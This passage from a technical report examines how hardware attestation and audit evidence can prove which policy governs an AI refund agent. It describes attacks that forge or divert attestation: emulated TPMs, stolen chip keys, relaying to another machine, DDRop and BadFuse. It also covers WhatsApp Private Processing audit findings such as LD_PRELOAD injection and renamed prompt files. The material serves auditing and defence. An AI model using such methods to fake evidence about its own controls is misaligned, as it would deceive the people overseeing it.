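When Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, described the gateway in July, its developers were still working on placing each record in a transparency log. They had yet to provide proof of how the gateway itself was built or conform to the emerging IETF standards that would let other software read the records. The example from June already has fields for the log entry and the build, so a filled-in field does not mean that the gateway can support it with evidence. PyPI links the published files of both TRACE and cMCP to their source code and to numbered entries in the public log run by Sigstore, a project for signing software. Those entries cover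 the published packages, not the records that a running gateway produces.

It is also unclear who leads the technical work. The Linux Foundation's announcement named the Coalition for Secure AI as host, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports that the foundation and OPAQUE later removed every mention of the coalition. The announcement also cites nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, which is weak evidence of use because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

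According to Siddique, attestation does not prove that the policy is the right one, and the record covers only the calls that pass through the gateway. Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, also notes that TRACE does not show that an agent's decisions were correct, safe or lawful. For example, a server that enforces a policy permitting every refund can produce a record with a matching hash, the mode `enforce` and the verdict `affirming`. Siddique's account is narrower and more accurate than that of OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, who said, according to Infosecurity Magazine, that general adoption of TRACE would make it possible to limit what AI agents do and to prove afterwards what they did.

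## Why the hardware's signing key should be believed

A TPM emulator on the insider's laptop can sign a quote with the verifier's nonce, the approved measurements and the newest policy version, while the real server pays refunds under the 2,000-euro policy. To reject this quote, the verifier must require proof that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip in the shop's own server and that nobody else has a copy of it.

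### Endorsement keys and attestation keys

A genuine TPM has a built-in key called the endorsement key. The manufacturer's certificate for this key chains to the manufacturer's root key, usually through an intermediate certificate. Some firmware TPMs don't store the endorsement key's certificate, so the verifier has to download it from the manufacturer.

The endorsement key normally only decrypts, so the TPM creates a separate attestation key to sign quotes. This is partly for privacy, because every service could recognise a machine that signed everything with one permanent key. The TPM can create a different attestation key for each service. The manufacturer never sees these keys and issues no certificates for them, so the insider could copy the public endorsement certificate from a real server and send it with an attestation key made on the laptop.

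An exchange called credential activation prevents this by showing that both keys are in the same chip:

1. The server sends the shop's enrolment service its endorsement certificate and the public half of its attestation key.
2. The service checks the certificate up to the manufacturer's root. It also checks the attestation key's attributes, which must state that the key is restricted and can never leave its TPM.
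3. The service encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key and ties it to the attestation key's name, a hash of that key's public half and attributes.
4. The server passes the encrypted secret to its TPM, which releases the secret only if it holds both the endorsement key and an attestation key with that name.
5. The server returns the secret, and the service records the attestation key as genuine.

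The laptop fails at step 4 because it lacks the endorsement key. If the insider forwards the encrypted secret to the real server, the server's TPM can decrypt the message but does not release the secret, because it does not hold the laptop's attestation key. The key's attributes matter because a TPM would use an unrestricted key to sign a forged quote.

### AMD, Intel and virtual TPMs

Confidential virtual machines also depend on a manufacturer's certificate, but AMD and Intel arrange their keys differently:

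| | TPM | AMD SEV-SNP | Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key that the manufacturer certifies | Endorsement key | Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) | Provisioning Certification Key (PCK) |
| Key that signs the evidence | A separate attestation key | The VCEK itself | A separate attestation key, certified with the PCK |
| Where the verifier finds the certificate | Usually in the TPM | AMD's key distribution service | Usually attached to the quote |
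| What identifies the machine | The endorsement key | A chip ID in the report | A platform ID in the PCK certificate |

AMD's key changes with the firmware version. On its earlier processors the key stayed the same, so an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, steal the key and then sign reports that claimed to come from new firmware. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how SEV-SNP is meant to prevent this. In simplified form, the chip starts with a root secret, s₂₅₅, and hashes it repeatedly:

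s₍ₙ₋₁₎ = H(sₙ)

Firmware with security version 10 receives s₁₀, the result of 245 hashes. It can hash once more to get s₉, but it cannot reverse the hash to get s₁₁. As long as the root secret stays secret, an attacker who breaks version 10 can forge reports only for version 10 and earlier, and a verifier that requires version 11 will reject them.

A virtual TPM is a program with no key from a chip factory, so its certificate normally comes from the cloud provider, and the chain ends at the provider's root key. If the host also runs the virtual TPM, a quote from it is in effect the provider's own statement about the shop's server. Azure's confidential virtual machines improve on this by running the virtual TPM in the guest's protected memory, and AMD's hardware report includes a hash that covers the virtual TPM's attestation key. A verifier that checks the hardware report first can trace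 the quote to AMD, though it still has to trust Microsoft's virtual TPM software.

### A genuine quote from the wrong machine

Suppose the insider gives up on emulators, buys a second-hand server of the same model as the shop's, and installs the approved software and the 200-euro policy on it at home. The server at work runs the 2,000-euro policy, and a script there forwards every message from the verifier to the server at home.

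The home server's TPM has a genuine manufacturer's certificate, passes credential activation and signs the new nonce, and its measurements match the approved values. The quote is accurate, but it describes a machine that doesn't issue refunds. The certificate can show that the manufacturer made the chip, but not that the shop owns it.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from one computer as if it belonged to another. Two applications accepted it while their workloads ran without any hardware protection.

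The shop fixes this by keeping an inventory. When a new server arrives, two employees record its endorsement key, location and job before the insider gets access. The verifier then accepts an attestation key only if the shop activated it against an endorsement key in the inventory, so it rejects the home server. As with the reference values, someone other than the server's administrator must control the inventory.

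For confidential virtual machines, *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the machine's owner sign a certificate for its chip ID. The verifier checks the hardware evidence as usual, then compares the chip ID in it with the one in the owner's certificate. Certifying the attestation key instead would require a new certificate after every firmware update. The prototype added about 5 milliseconds to each check on Intel hardware. It also handled Arm's equivalent, but only in an emulator, because no production hardware was available.

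Chip makers have their own versions. AMD can certify a signing key for a particular cloud provider, so that a report shows whose machine produced it, but Sakurai reads AMD's documentation as limiting this to cloud providers. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft by Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), describes Intel's version, a signed statement that one platform belongs to a named owner. Intel's tool makes these statements valid for five years by default. If the shop sold a server after one year, the statement could still name the shop as owner for another four, unless the shop could withdraw it. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods, and Sakurai's design includes a revocation list for such cases.

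Even with an inventory, the insider could forward messages between two of the shop's own servers, so that a test server with the approved policy answers in place of the production server. Recording each server's job helps, and so does encrypting the payment credential to the attested server's temporary key, as Weight Custody Manifests do with model keys.

Researchers disagree about how well such binding works on network connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into attested TLS, which attaches hardware evidence to an encrypted connection. The researchers tested seven ways of attaching it, and none stopped an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine. Affected systems include WhatsApp's private AI service and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. Sakurai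 argues that the better methods fail only if a private key leaks, and that a leak would require physical access to the machine. But this assumes that the software inside the TEE never leaks a key through an ordinary bug, which is a strong assumption for a policy gateway.

### Attacks on the keys

Both credential activation and the inventory assume that the private key has never left the chip. Researchers have repeatedly got such keys out, or obtained false evidence without them:

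| Attack | Target | What the attacker gains | Access needed | Equipment cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM-Fail (2020) | Intel's firmware TPM and an STMicroelectronics TPM chip | Private signing keys | Software on the machine | None | Firmware updates |
| faulTPM (2023) | AMD's firmware TPM on some consumer processors | The TPM's internal secrets | A few hours with the opened machine | About $200 | Physical security or a separate TPM chip |
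| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, keys inside a guest on AMD | Physical access and control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | A physically secure site |
| BadFuse (2026) | First-generation AMD SEV-SNP processors | The root secret behind the signing keys | Control of the host and its firmware | None | Rejecting that processor generation |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX, and to a lesser extent AMD SEV-SNP | False measurements with a genuine signature on Intel | One short visit, then control of the host | $159 in parts | A physically secure site |
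| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP | Access to guest memory and forged reports | Control of the host | None | A fix from AMD |

The two TPM attacks are mainly of historical interest. TPM-Fail recovered a key from Intel's firmware TPM in 4 to 20 minutes, and the manufacturers fixed the flaw. *AMD and Winbond vulnerabilities let attackers brute-force BitLocker PINs* (Ferreira, November 2026) reported newer flaws that cut the maximum time to guess a six-digit disk-encryption PIN from 19 years to 20 days. These flaws weaken secrets that a PIN protects but do not expose the signing key. Machines with the affected Winbond memory chips need new hardware.

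TEE.fail matters more for confidential virtual machines. Chuang and colleagues used second-hand equipment to build a device that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory, a set-up previously estimated to cost around $170,000. They extracted the PCK, the key that certifies attestation keys, from fully updated Intel machines. They could then sign a report containing any measurement for software running without protection. A server running the refund agent could therefore present a valid Intel signature on the 200-euro policy's hash without ever having loaded the policy.

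In their summary of TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues report extracting attestation keys only from Intel systems. On AMD, they extracted signing keys that ordinary software was using inside a guest. These keys do not let an attacker forge AMD's hardware reports, but the result is still serious for the shop because the cMCP gateway signs its records with such a key. People often overstate the AMD result. Siddique, for example, writes that TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from both AMD and Intel systems.

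Both manufacturers consider the attack outside the protection their products promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory. Intel (2025) advises customers to understand how the machines they rely on are physically protected, and says owners can show which machines they control.

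This answer is reasonable for a shop that rents from a large cloud provider with guarded buildings. It is much weaker for services that accept a machine from any stranger with valid evidence, and Chuang and colleagues found several such services. An inventory helps here too, because Intel's certificate ties a stolen key to the platform it came from. An attacker who steals a key from a server at home can imitate only that server, which is not on the shop's list.

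*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a physical attack that is cheaper and easier to hide than earlier ones. It uses a device that costs $159 in parts and takes minutes to install. After that, the attacker can work entirely through software. On Intel TDX, the attacker can start a virtual machine with a backdoor and replace its launch measurement with an approved one. Intel's trusted software then produces a valid report of the false measurement. The attacker never steals a key, so a verifier with perfect evidence about the key would still accept the report.

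BadFuse requires no physical access to the machine. Shen and Qin loaded old firmware on a first-generation SEV-SNP processor and extracted the root secret, from which anyone can calculate the key for every firmware version. A verifier that requires version 11 or later therefore gains no protection. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's 2021 update helps a machine that runs it, but the reply doesn't address the main problem, which is that an attacker can reinstall the old firmware, extract the root secret and sign as the newest version. An inventory of enrolled machines doesn't help either if the shop owns the server, because the insider could attack the enrolled machine.

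XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes another attack that uses only software. A malicious host interferes with the processor's start-up so that important memory protections are never set up. The host can then alter a guest's memory or forge valid reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers it alongside Skyfall, which also exposes guests' data. Mior is more serious for the refund agent because it lets the host change the limit as well as read it.

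### Revocation and firmware recovery

When a key leaks, the manufacturer can add its certificate to a revocation list, and verifiers with the new list will reject signatures that depend on that certificate. After TEE.fail, the researchers released a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its lists in November 2025 and told verifiers to download them again. It noted that the checking tool supplied with the bot still accepted the fakes because it used a stored copy of the old list. The shop's verifier would also accept them if it downloaded the list once and kept using that copy.

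A manufacturer can revoke a stolen key only if it knows about the theft, and an attacker who wants refunds has no reason to publish the key. Sakurai adds that reporting a stolen key and waiting for the manufacturer to act takes time. The shop can remove a suspect server from its own inventory within minutes.

Firmware recovery deals with flaws that affect many machines. The manufacturer releases an update, the updated machines get new keys or certificates, and verifiers stop accepting the old version. The Trusted Computing Group points out that this is most useful when a flaw could make a device misreport its own state. With AMD's chained secrets, for example, a machine with old firmware cannot calculate the new version's key, whatever it reports about itself.

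Recovery fails if the root secret leaks, as in BadFuse. It also does little against an attacker who still has a TEE.fail device in the server and can extract the new key as well. Someone could also take the key from a second-hand processor months or years before the shop installs it and use it later, as Elod notes in a question on Intel's forum, *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*. Sakurai suggests resetting such secrets when a machine enters service, which Intel's SGX Factory Reset can do. A shop with one agent would probably do better to buy new servers from a known supplier.

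### Old evidence after a leak

Suppose an auditor examines a quote dated March 3 and learns that the server's attestation key leaked at some point. The signature still verifies, but someone with the leaked key could have forged the quote yesterday and dated it March 3. The nonce does not rule this out, because a forger could have invented it too.

The auditor needs a record from outside the server that shows when the quote existed. This could be an entry in a transparency log, or the verifier's own protected record of the nonce it sent and the answer it received. The auditor then compares that date with the earliest time at which someone could have stolen the key:

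| Evidence | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|
| An outside record dates it before the earliest possible theft | The leak does not weaken it |
| An outside record dates it after the earliest possible theft | The thief may have forged it |
| No outside record of its date | It proves nothing about any date |

The earliest date the key could have been stolen is often hard to establish. If a new server went straight into a locked room in January and someone broke the lock in June, evidence logged in March is probably sound against a physical attack. If the server was second-hand, the key could have been stolen before the server produced any quotes for the shop. The lock doesn't protect against an attack such as BadFuse, so in that case the earliest date depends on when an attacker first controlled the host.

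A leaked key removes one reason to believe the records, but it does not show that any particular refund was wrong. The auditor then has to rely on other evidence, such as the payment provider's own list of refunds, where a 1,900-euro refund would still appear.

### Does attestation only move the trust?

Sokolov acknowledges that hardware attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". The shop has to trust AMD or Intel instead of its administrator. It cannot inspect the companies' factories, and much of their security firmware is secret.

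According to Asad and colleagues, a user of SEV-SNP must assume that AMD put no backdoor in the chip, kept its root keys safe, wrote firmware without exploitable flaws and served authentic certificates. BadFuse and Mior show that some of these assumptions have already failed. The user must also trust the cloud provider not to tamper physically with the machine, while distrusting the same company's software. De Meulemeester and colleagues question this trust, since a rogue technician or a government order could provide the brief physical access that DDRop needs.

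Siddique replies that attestation reduces the number of parties one has to trust, though not to zero. That seems right for the refund agent. Without attestation, anyone with an administrator's password could change the limit unnoticed, including the insider, a contractor or a thief with a stolen laptop. Doing so despite attestation would require exploiting a hardware flaw, gaining access to the machine itself, or corrupting the people who approve policies and run the verifier. AMD must still be trusted with its root key, but its staff are unlikely to risk that key for a fraudulent refund.

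The reply is weaker against an attacker with more resources. A flaw in a processor model exposes every customer who relies on it, rather than the single shop that a stolen password would expose. Trusted Computing Group concedes that checking hashes and serial numbers offers little protection if a state compels the provider to install compromised software. It also notes that cloud providers increasingly make their own chips. When they do, the customer has to trust the hardware on the word of the same company they wanted to check.

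A customer with more at stake could require evidence from two manufacturers for the same policy, such as an AMD report and a quote from another company's TPM chip. A forger would then have to defeat both. Sakurai objects that TPMs add delay and have their own weaknesses, citing TPM-Fail. According to Sakurai, *Proof of Cloud* (2025), which uses TPMs to show that a confidential virtual machine is in a provider's data centre, measured about 550 milliseconds for a quote from a physical TPM. The security objection applies when a verifier relies on the TPM alone, as that design does for location. If the verifier requires both signatures, an attacker who breaks the TPM must still forge the AMD report. The half-second delay is also small for a check made before a refund.

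## What two audits of WhatsApp's private AI service found

WhatsApp's Private Processing tests most of the attestation chain in one working service. It lets people use AI on their private messages, for example to summarise unread messages in a group chat. Phones cannot run large enough models for this, so the messages must go to the servers of Meta, which owns WhatsApp. Meta designed the service to protect those messages from its staff. Two security companies examined it and published the flaws they found.

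A program called the orchestrator receives the phone's messages in a confidential virtual machine protected by AMD SEV-SNP. It sends them to a model that writes the summary. A second model, the Output Guard, then checks the summary against Meta's standards. Each model runs in its own confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA GPU. Before the phone sends any messages, it checks AMD's signed report and checks that Cloudflare, an outside company, has signed the same measurement for a public log. If either check fails, the phone closes the connection. The phone is therefore both the verifier and the relying party. The insider is a Meta engineer.

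The log also covers files that act as policies. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes three system prompts. Two are templates for summarising long and short conversations, and the third specifies what the Output Guard should check. The log holds hashes of the prompts, while their text stays private. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated October 2026) also lists log entries for the thresholds used in integrity checks.

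### Scope and method

Meta hired both companies. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings from 12 weeks of work, eight of them high-severity. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) explain in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* that six consultants shared that work in February 2025. The consultants had the source code and access to running machines, and tested the virtual machines with modified hypervisors and altered disk images. They did not attempt physical attacks.

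NCC Group spent 115 person-days on its review in the first half of 2025. Its consultants mostly read source code but also ran some tests in development environments. They reported 21 findings, three of medium severity and none of high. Neither auditor reviewed the services that Cloudflare and Fastly run, including the Fastly relay that hides users' internet addresses from Meta.

At least seven problems appear in both reports, but the two teams sometimes rated them very differently:

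| Problem | Hess and colleagues | Bakos Lang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The measurement omits environment settings | High | Low |
| The phone believes the firmware's own version number | High | Low |
| The evidence could come from a machine outside Meta | High | Low |
| The phone accepts old software images indefinitely | Informational | Medium |

The ratings differ partly because NCC Group combines an attack's harm and difficulty into one rating, while Trail of Bits rates difficulty separately.

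### Environment settings loaded after measurement

Trail of Bits' finding 13 shows how an attestation can stay valid while the system's behaviour changes. The host gives each virtual machine a virtual disk of certificates and settings. During start-up, the virtual machine copies some files from this disk into its own file system. One contains environment variables, which the virtual machine passes to a small monitoring program that runs with full administrator rights.

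The measurement did not cover this disk, so an engineer with login access to the host could add a variable called `LD_PRELOAD`, which makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before the program's own code runs. In the attack Hess and colleagues describe, the engineer puts a malicious library on the same disk and names it `evil.json`. The virtual machine copies the file because it accepts any file ending in `.json` in the folder for Cloudflare's proofs, and Linux loads the library whatever its file extension. The library then replaces the main service with a copy that writes users' messages to the logs.

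Throughout the attack, the launch measurement matches the approved image, AMD's signature is genuine, and Cloudflare has signed the measurement, so the phone sends the messages. The coverage link fails because the measurement omits a file that could determine which code ran.

The attacker could also change a system prompt in memory after the virtual machine had checked its hash. If the refund agent had this flaw, the insider could replace the whole policy engine while the hash of the 200-euro policy stayed correct.

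Meta's fix leaves the file unmeasured but restricts its contents. The virtual machine now accepts only a fixed list of variable names. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, underscores or dashes. `LD_PRELOAD` is not on the list, and no value can contain the slashes used in file paths. According to Bakos Lang and colleagues, Meta could not readily measure the settings because they describe its internal network and may change quickly.

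This works for network settings but would be a poor fix for the shop. If the permitted names included the gateway's mode, the value `log_only` would pass the filter because it contains only letters and an underscore.

NCC Group's team traced the same file through the same scripts. Its finding describes undetected changes to internet addresses and port numbers but doesn't mention running malicious code, which probably explains the low rating. Yet the team recommended that attestation cover the complete configuration, which was the stricter of the two recommendations.

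### Unmeasured hardware tables

Finding 17 concerns ACPI tables, which describe a machine's hardware to its operating system. They can contain small programs that the operating system runs as it starts. The host supplied these tables, and the launch measurement did not cover them.

Hess and colleagues created a table describing a fake device whose start-up routine wrote the value `DEADBEEF` to a chosen address in the virtual machine's memory. They then read that address from inside the virtual machine and found the value. A malicious host could use the same method to read messages or install its own code, and the attestation would still pass.

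Here too, the attestation did not cover an input, but Meta was able to measure this one. The launch measurement now includes the table's expected hash, and a new boot loader checks the host's table against that hash.

### Replayed evidence and old firmware

Finding 7 was that the phone could not tell whether an attestation report was current. AMD's report contained a hash of the server's public key, which tied the key to the measured software. But it contained no nonce from the phone, so the same report could be reused for any number of connections.

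An attacker therefore had to break into a virtual machine only once to gain what Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* calls "a permanent backdoor". Meta engineers, for example, could buy an AMD server, start the genuine WhatsApp image on it and extract the private key by tampering with the memory. They could then put an ordinary computer on Meta's network with the stolen key and the old report, and phones would send it their messages.

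The phone now sends a nonce when it opens the connection, Meta includes that nonce in each report, and the phone checks it. This stops replay but does not by itself address the diverted connections described in later research from TU Dresden. Trail of Bits recommends a stronger design that ties the attestation to all the messages exchanged to set up the connection.

Finding 8 was that the phone relied on the attestation report for the version of AMD's firmware. The firmware writes that report itself, so compromised old firmware could report the latest version number, even though it could sign only with an older version's key. The phone now compares the report with AMD's certificate for the signing key, which also gives the firmware version, and requires a minimum version.

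Any minimum version requirement, including this one, fails if the chip's root secret leaks. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to use only AMD's Genoa processors or later, noting that researchers had already extracted keys for arbitrary firmware versions from the previous generation, Milan, by disturbing the processors' voltage.

### Evidence from any AMD processor

The phone also accepted a valid report from any suitable AMD processor in any location (finding 10). Keys that researchers had extracted from some processors were freely available online, and AMD was still issuing certificates for those chips. Bakos Lang and colleagues add that AMD's revocation lists do not cover individual chips. An engineer at Meta could use one of these published keys to sign a report with the approved measurement and then read the messages that phones sent.

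NCC Group's lower rating makes more sense for an attacker outside Meta. The phone also encrypts its requests to a key held by Meta's gateway, so an outsider with a stolen AMD key would still need access to Meta's systems. That encryption gives little protection against a Meta engineer, who may already have that access.

Meta only partly fixed the problem. It now records each server's hardware identity on first use and publishes a hash of the processor's certificate in Cloudflare's log. Researchers can use the log to check whether Meta has enrolled a chip whose key is known to be stolen, but not to detect a key that someone stole secretly before enrolment.

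Hess and colleagues also recommended physical controls. Meta would keep the servers in locked enclosures with numbered seals, and staff would watch new hardware being installed. Each server would hold its enrolment key only in memory, so the key would be erased if someone opened the enclosure and triggered a switch that cut the power.

### Images that outsiders could not rebuild

Cloudflare's log can show researchers which software image Meta uses, but not whether the image is safe. Finding 18 was that nobody outside Meta could build the same image from source code and compare the hashes. Someone at Meta had also compiled the boot loader by hand and stored it where a single developer could replace it unnoticed.

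In an example from Hess and colleagues, such a developer could slip an altered boot loader into a legitimate update, so that the approved measurement includes it. The altered boot loader compares only the first 4 bytes of a 32-byte hash. Four bytes have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values, so an ordinary computer can try variations of a malicious start-up file until one matches. Matching all 32 bytes would be infeasible. The altered boot loader behaves normally in tests, so a reviewer without the source would probably miss the change.

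This undermines the approval link, because reviewers approve source code while the phone checks the hash of a finished image. Meta has since automated its builds and now tracks where each component comes from, which makes it harder for one developer to make a secret change. But when Trail of Bits finished its report in August 2025, outsiders still could not fully reproduce the images, so they could inspect the published images but not confirm that they came from the source code the auditors had read. Meta had promised that April, in *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025), that independent researchers would be able to "continuously verify" the system's architecture and integrity.

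### Problems with the prompt files

Finding 19 has only a low severity rating, but it is the one closest to the refund policy. Meta hashed a folder of prompts by hashing each file's contents in order of file name and then hashing the results together. The names themselves were not part of the hash. If the shop did this with its refund and wholesale policies, the insider could rename them:

| | First file | Second file |
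|---|---|---|
| Approved | `refund_policy.cedar`, limit 200 | `wholesale_policy.cedar`, limit 5,000 |
| Renamed | `old_policy.cedar`, limit 200 | `refund_policy.cedar`, limit 5,000 |

Both folders have the same hash, but in the second one the refund agent's limit is 5,000 euros. The shop's manifest avoids this because it lists each file's name next to its hash.

The virtual machine was supposed to check the prompts and models against their log entries before the main service started. When Hess and colleagues altered one of these files, the check failed and printed an error, but the service started anyway (finding 23). The service's settings made Linux run the check first, but Meta's build tool ignored the line that required the check to succeed. Meta fixed this, and tests showed that a failed check now stops the service.

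The orchestrator's code had a similar mistake. It had a setting for turning off calls to the model, but one function returned a message that the model was disabled and then sent the user's request to the model anyway.

Phones also did not check which of Cloudflare's logs a proof came from (finding 20, high severity). An engineer could have entered a malicious image in a test log that nobody monitored, and phones would have accepted it. The app now has a list of trusted logs.

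### What Meta left unfixed

Before launch, Meta fully resolved 16 of Trail of Bits' 28 findings and partly resolved four. Six of the eight high-severity findings were among the 16, and the other two, on Meta's machines and reproducible images, were among the four. Meta left eight findings unresolved and gave a reason for each:

| Finding | Severity | Meta's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Staff could narrow down users by region | Informational | This will be difficult once many people use the service |
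| 5. The app can log sensitive data | Low | Code review and collecting less data reduce the risk |
| 6. Usage data could help to identify users | Informational | Meta has seen no evidence that it does |
| 12. A future quantum computer could decrypt recorded traffic | Informational | Meta is working on new encryption, and users' anonymity makes the attack unlikely |
| 16. The length of a response can reveal information | Low | A sophisticated attack would reveal very little |
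| 19. Renamed files keep the same hash | Low | Private files contain no code that the system runs |
| 26. Processor caches may leak users' text | Informational | Meta will follow the research and keep strengthening the system |
| 27. The log depends on Cloudflare's honesty | Informational | Two companies would have to cooperate in an attack |

Most of these reasons are sensible for low-severity findings. The answer to finding 19 is weak for prompts, because a prompt can change what a model does without containing any code. Meta also cites its code reviews and access controls, but the service is supposed to protect users even if Meta's staff get around those. The audit report lists finding 19 as resolved in its summary but as unresolved in its detailed results.

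NCC Group counted 16 of its 21 findings as fixed. Meta accepted the risk of four others. NCC Group marked the last finding, which concerned evidence from outside machines, as not fixed because Meta was still developing a solution.

### The artifact log in October 2026

At first, phones accepted an old image for as long as Cloudflare's signature on it was valid, even if researchers had since found a serious flaw in the image. By April 2025, according to Bakos Lang and colleagues, every log entry expired after 90 days. Hess and colleagues later reported a period of three weeks for virtual machine images. The October 2026 white paper gives weeks for those images and months for models.

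Expiry requires a clock that the host cannot set. Meta first solved this by using the later of the virtual machine's time and the phone's. The white paper also describes a timer in the AMD processor that the host cannot alter. The virtual machine sets this timer from an authenticated time service when it starts.

Meta can also revoke an entry early. It publishes a new revocation list every three hours, and each list's signature is valid for 24 hours. A malicious host could keep presenting an old list until its signature expires, so a revoked image could stay in use for up to a day, compared with three weeks if Meta relied on expiry alone.

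Researchers may wait longer than that to see an image. When an update contains a security fix that another company has not yet announced, Meta may delay releasing the image, typically for up to 90 days. If the image expires after three weeks, it could handle users' messages for the entire time it is in use before any outsider inspects it. Trail of Bits had recommended a fixed maximum delay, or an independent reviewer for images that Meta could not release promptly.

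The log is also weaker than transparency logs that use a tree of hashes. The white paper calls it append-only, but a footnote describes it as "a simple log maintained by a third party". Cloudflare signs each entry, but the entries aren't linked to one another, so two researchers would have to compare every entry to find out whether Cloudflare had shown them different histories. NCC Group objected to Meta's use of "inclusion proof" for these signatures, because the term normally implies a tree of hashes.

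Users depend on Cloudflare and Fastly not to help Meta cheat. Bakos Lang and colleagues observe that both companies have contracts with Meta but not with WhatsApp's users, so the threat to their reputations is what ultimately restrains them.

### What an audit paid for by the operator can show

Meta chose and paid the auditors, supplied the design documents, and wrote the seven assurances against which NCC Group judged the service. The reports still describe working attacks and list problems that Meta declined to fix. Being hired by Meta also gave the auditors access to source code and running servers, without which they might never have found the unmeasured settings file.

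Two reviews were clearly better than one. Only NCC Group reported that a malicious host could attach a network connection to the virtual machine and use it to take data out, and only Trail of Bits reported the attack through hardware tables. If seven problems appear in both reports, only one team reported each of the other 35. Some of that difference comes from scope and from what each team considered worth listing, but a third team would probably have found more problems.

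The reviews also describe the service as it was in 2025. NCC Group cautions that the code was still changing and that the launched version might differ. At that time the service summarised text, and NCC Group considered it safe from instructions hidden in images because it did not accept images. It advised Meta to reconsider this risk if the service began accepting them. The 2026 white paper also covers calls, media and web searches.

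Researchers can examine the new images that Meta releases, but changes to the prompts are harder to track. NCC Group read all three prompts in 2025 and considered them suitable for their tasks. If Meta has rewritten the Output Guard's prompt since then, outsiders can see a new hash in the log but cannot tell whether the new prompt is stricter or looser. Bakos Lang and colleagues suggested depositing copies of the private files with an independent party, so that someone could establish in a later dispute exactly which prompt the service had used.

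## What an end-to-end audit should verify

An end-to-end audit tests whether the approved policy currently governs the running agent. For the refund agent, the auditor traces the 200-euro limit from the people who approved it to the payment system and tries to break each of the eight links along the way.

Other kinds of review cover less. A certificate for one component, such as the HSM's FIPS 140-3 certificate, shows that a laboratory tested that model, but not who can use the shop's key. Penetration testers look for a way in, usually within a fixed time. If they find none, the shop learns about the routes they tried, but they may never have checked whether the approvers saw the file that the servers load. A document review compares written procedures with a standard. WhatsApp's service started even though a start-up check failed, and a document review could easily have missed this because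 the written settings required the check.

### What the auditor needs

The auditor needs a good deal of access, and should use it to produce evidence independently of the shop:

| What the shop provides | What the auditor does with it | What the auditor should not accept instead |
|---|---|---|
| Source code and the build process | Builds the loader, engine and gateway, and computes their hashes | The shop's own list of hashes |
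| Live machines | Chooses them, sends new nonces and traces what the programs read | A demonstration server or saved quotes |
| HSM logs and signing rules | Matches every signature with an approved change | A summary from the HSM's administrator |
| The verifier's program and rules | Reads the rules and checks raw quotes with a separate verifier | A list of servers that passed |

Some evidence should come from outside the shop. The auditor should download root certificates and revocation lists from the hardware manufacturers. The list of refunds should come from the payment provider, because an insider who can edit the agent's log probably cannot edit the provider's records.

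With good records, the auditor can pick one refund from that list and work backwards. NVIDIA's *Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* requires the verifier to give a reason for each pass or failure, and the key service to record a key ID, a request ID and the policy version. The auditor looks for the credential used to pay the refund, the request that released the credential, the verdict that allowed the release, the reference value used to reach that verdict, and the approval of that value. A missing step is a finding even if the refund was only 20 euros.

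### The audit programme

Most of the programme consists of negative tests, in which the auditor does something the system should refuse.

| Link | Question | Evidence to collect | Negative test | Pass condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Did the right people approve these exact bytes? | HSM log, signing rules, manifest, interviews with approvers | Submit a changed manifest with approvals collected for another one | The HSM refuses, and every past signature matches an approved change |
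| Coverage | Does the measurement include everything that affects a decision? | A trace of everything the loader, engine and gateway read | Change a setting outside the measured files. Separately, switch blocking off | The payment service refuses the server, or the change affects no decision |
| Same bytes | Does the engine use what the server measured? | Loader's source code, measurement list | Replace the policy and trigger a reload in mid-session | No refund goes through under the new file until it passes a check |
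| Gate | Does the agent stop without a valid verdict? | Credential lifetimes, key service log | Shut down the verifier | Refunds stop by the time the credential expires |
| Mediation | Can a refund avoid the gateway? | Network rules, all payment credentials, the provider's list of refunds | Call the refund tool directly from the agent's server, then from a laptop | Both calls fail, and every past refund matches a gateway record |
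| Match | Does the measurement equal the approved value? | Reference values, the auditor's own hashes | Change one byte of the policy | The verifier rejects the policy's hash, and the key service withholds the credential |
| Currency | Are the evidence and the policy version both current? | Nonce records, minimum version | Load an older signed version. Separately, replay an old quote | The verifier rejects the old version despite a new nonce, and the old quote despite correct measurements |
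| Key | Did genuine, enrolled hardware sign the evidence? | Inventory, certificates, revocation lists | Send a quote signed with a revoked key, then one from an emulator | The verifier rejects both, although the signatures are mathematically valid |

Each test needs a control, because otherwise a network fault could be mistaken for a refusal. The auditor first confirms that the unaltered system pays a 20-euro refund, then makes one change, then undoes it and confirms that the system pays again.

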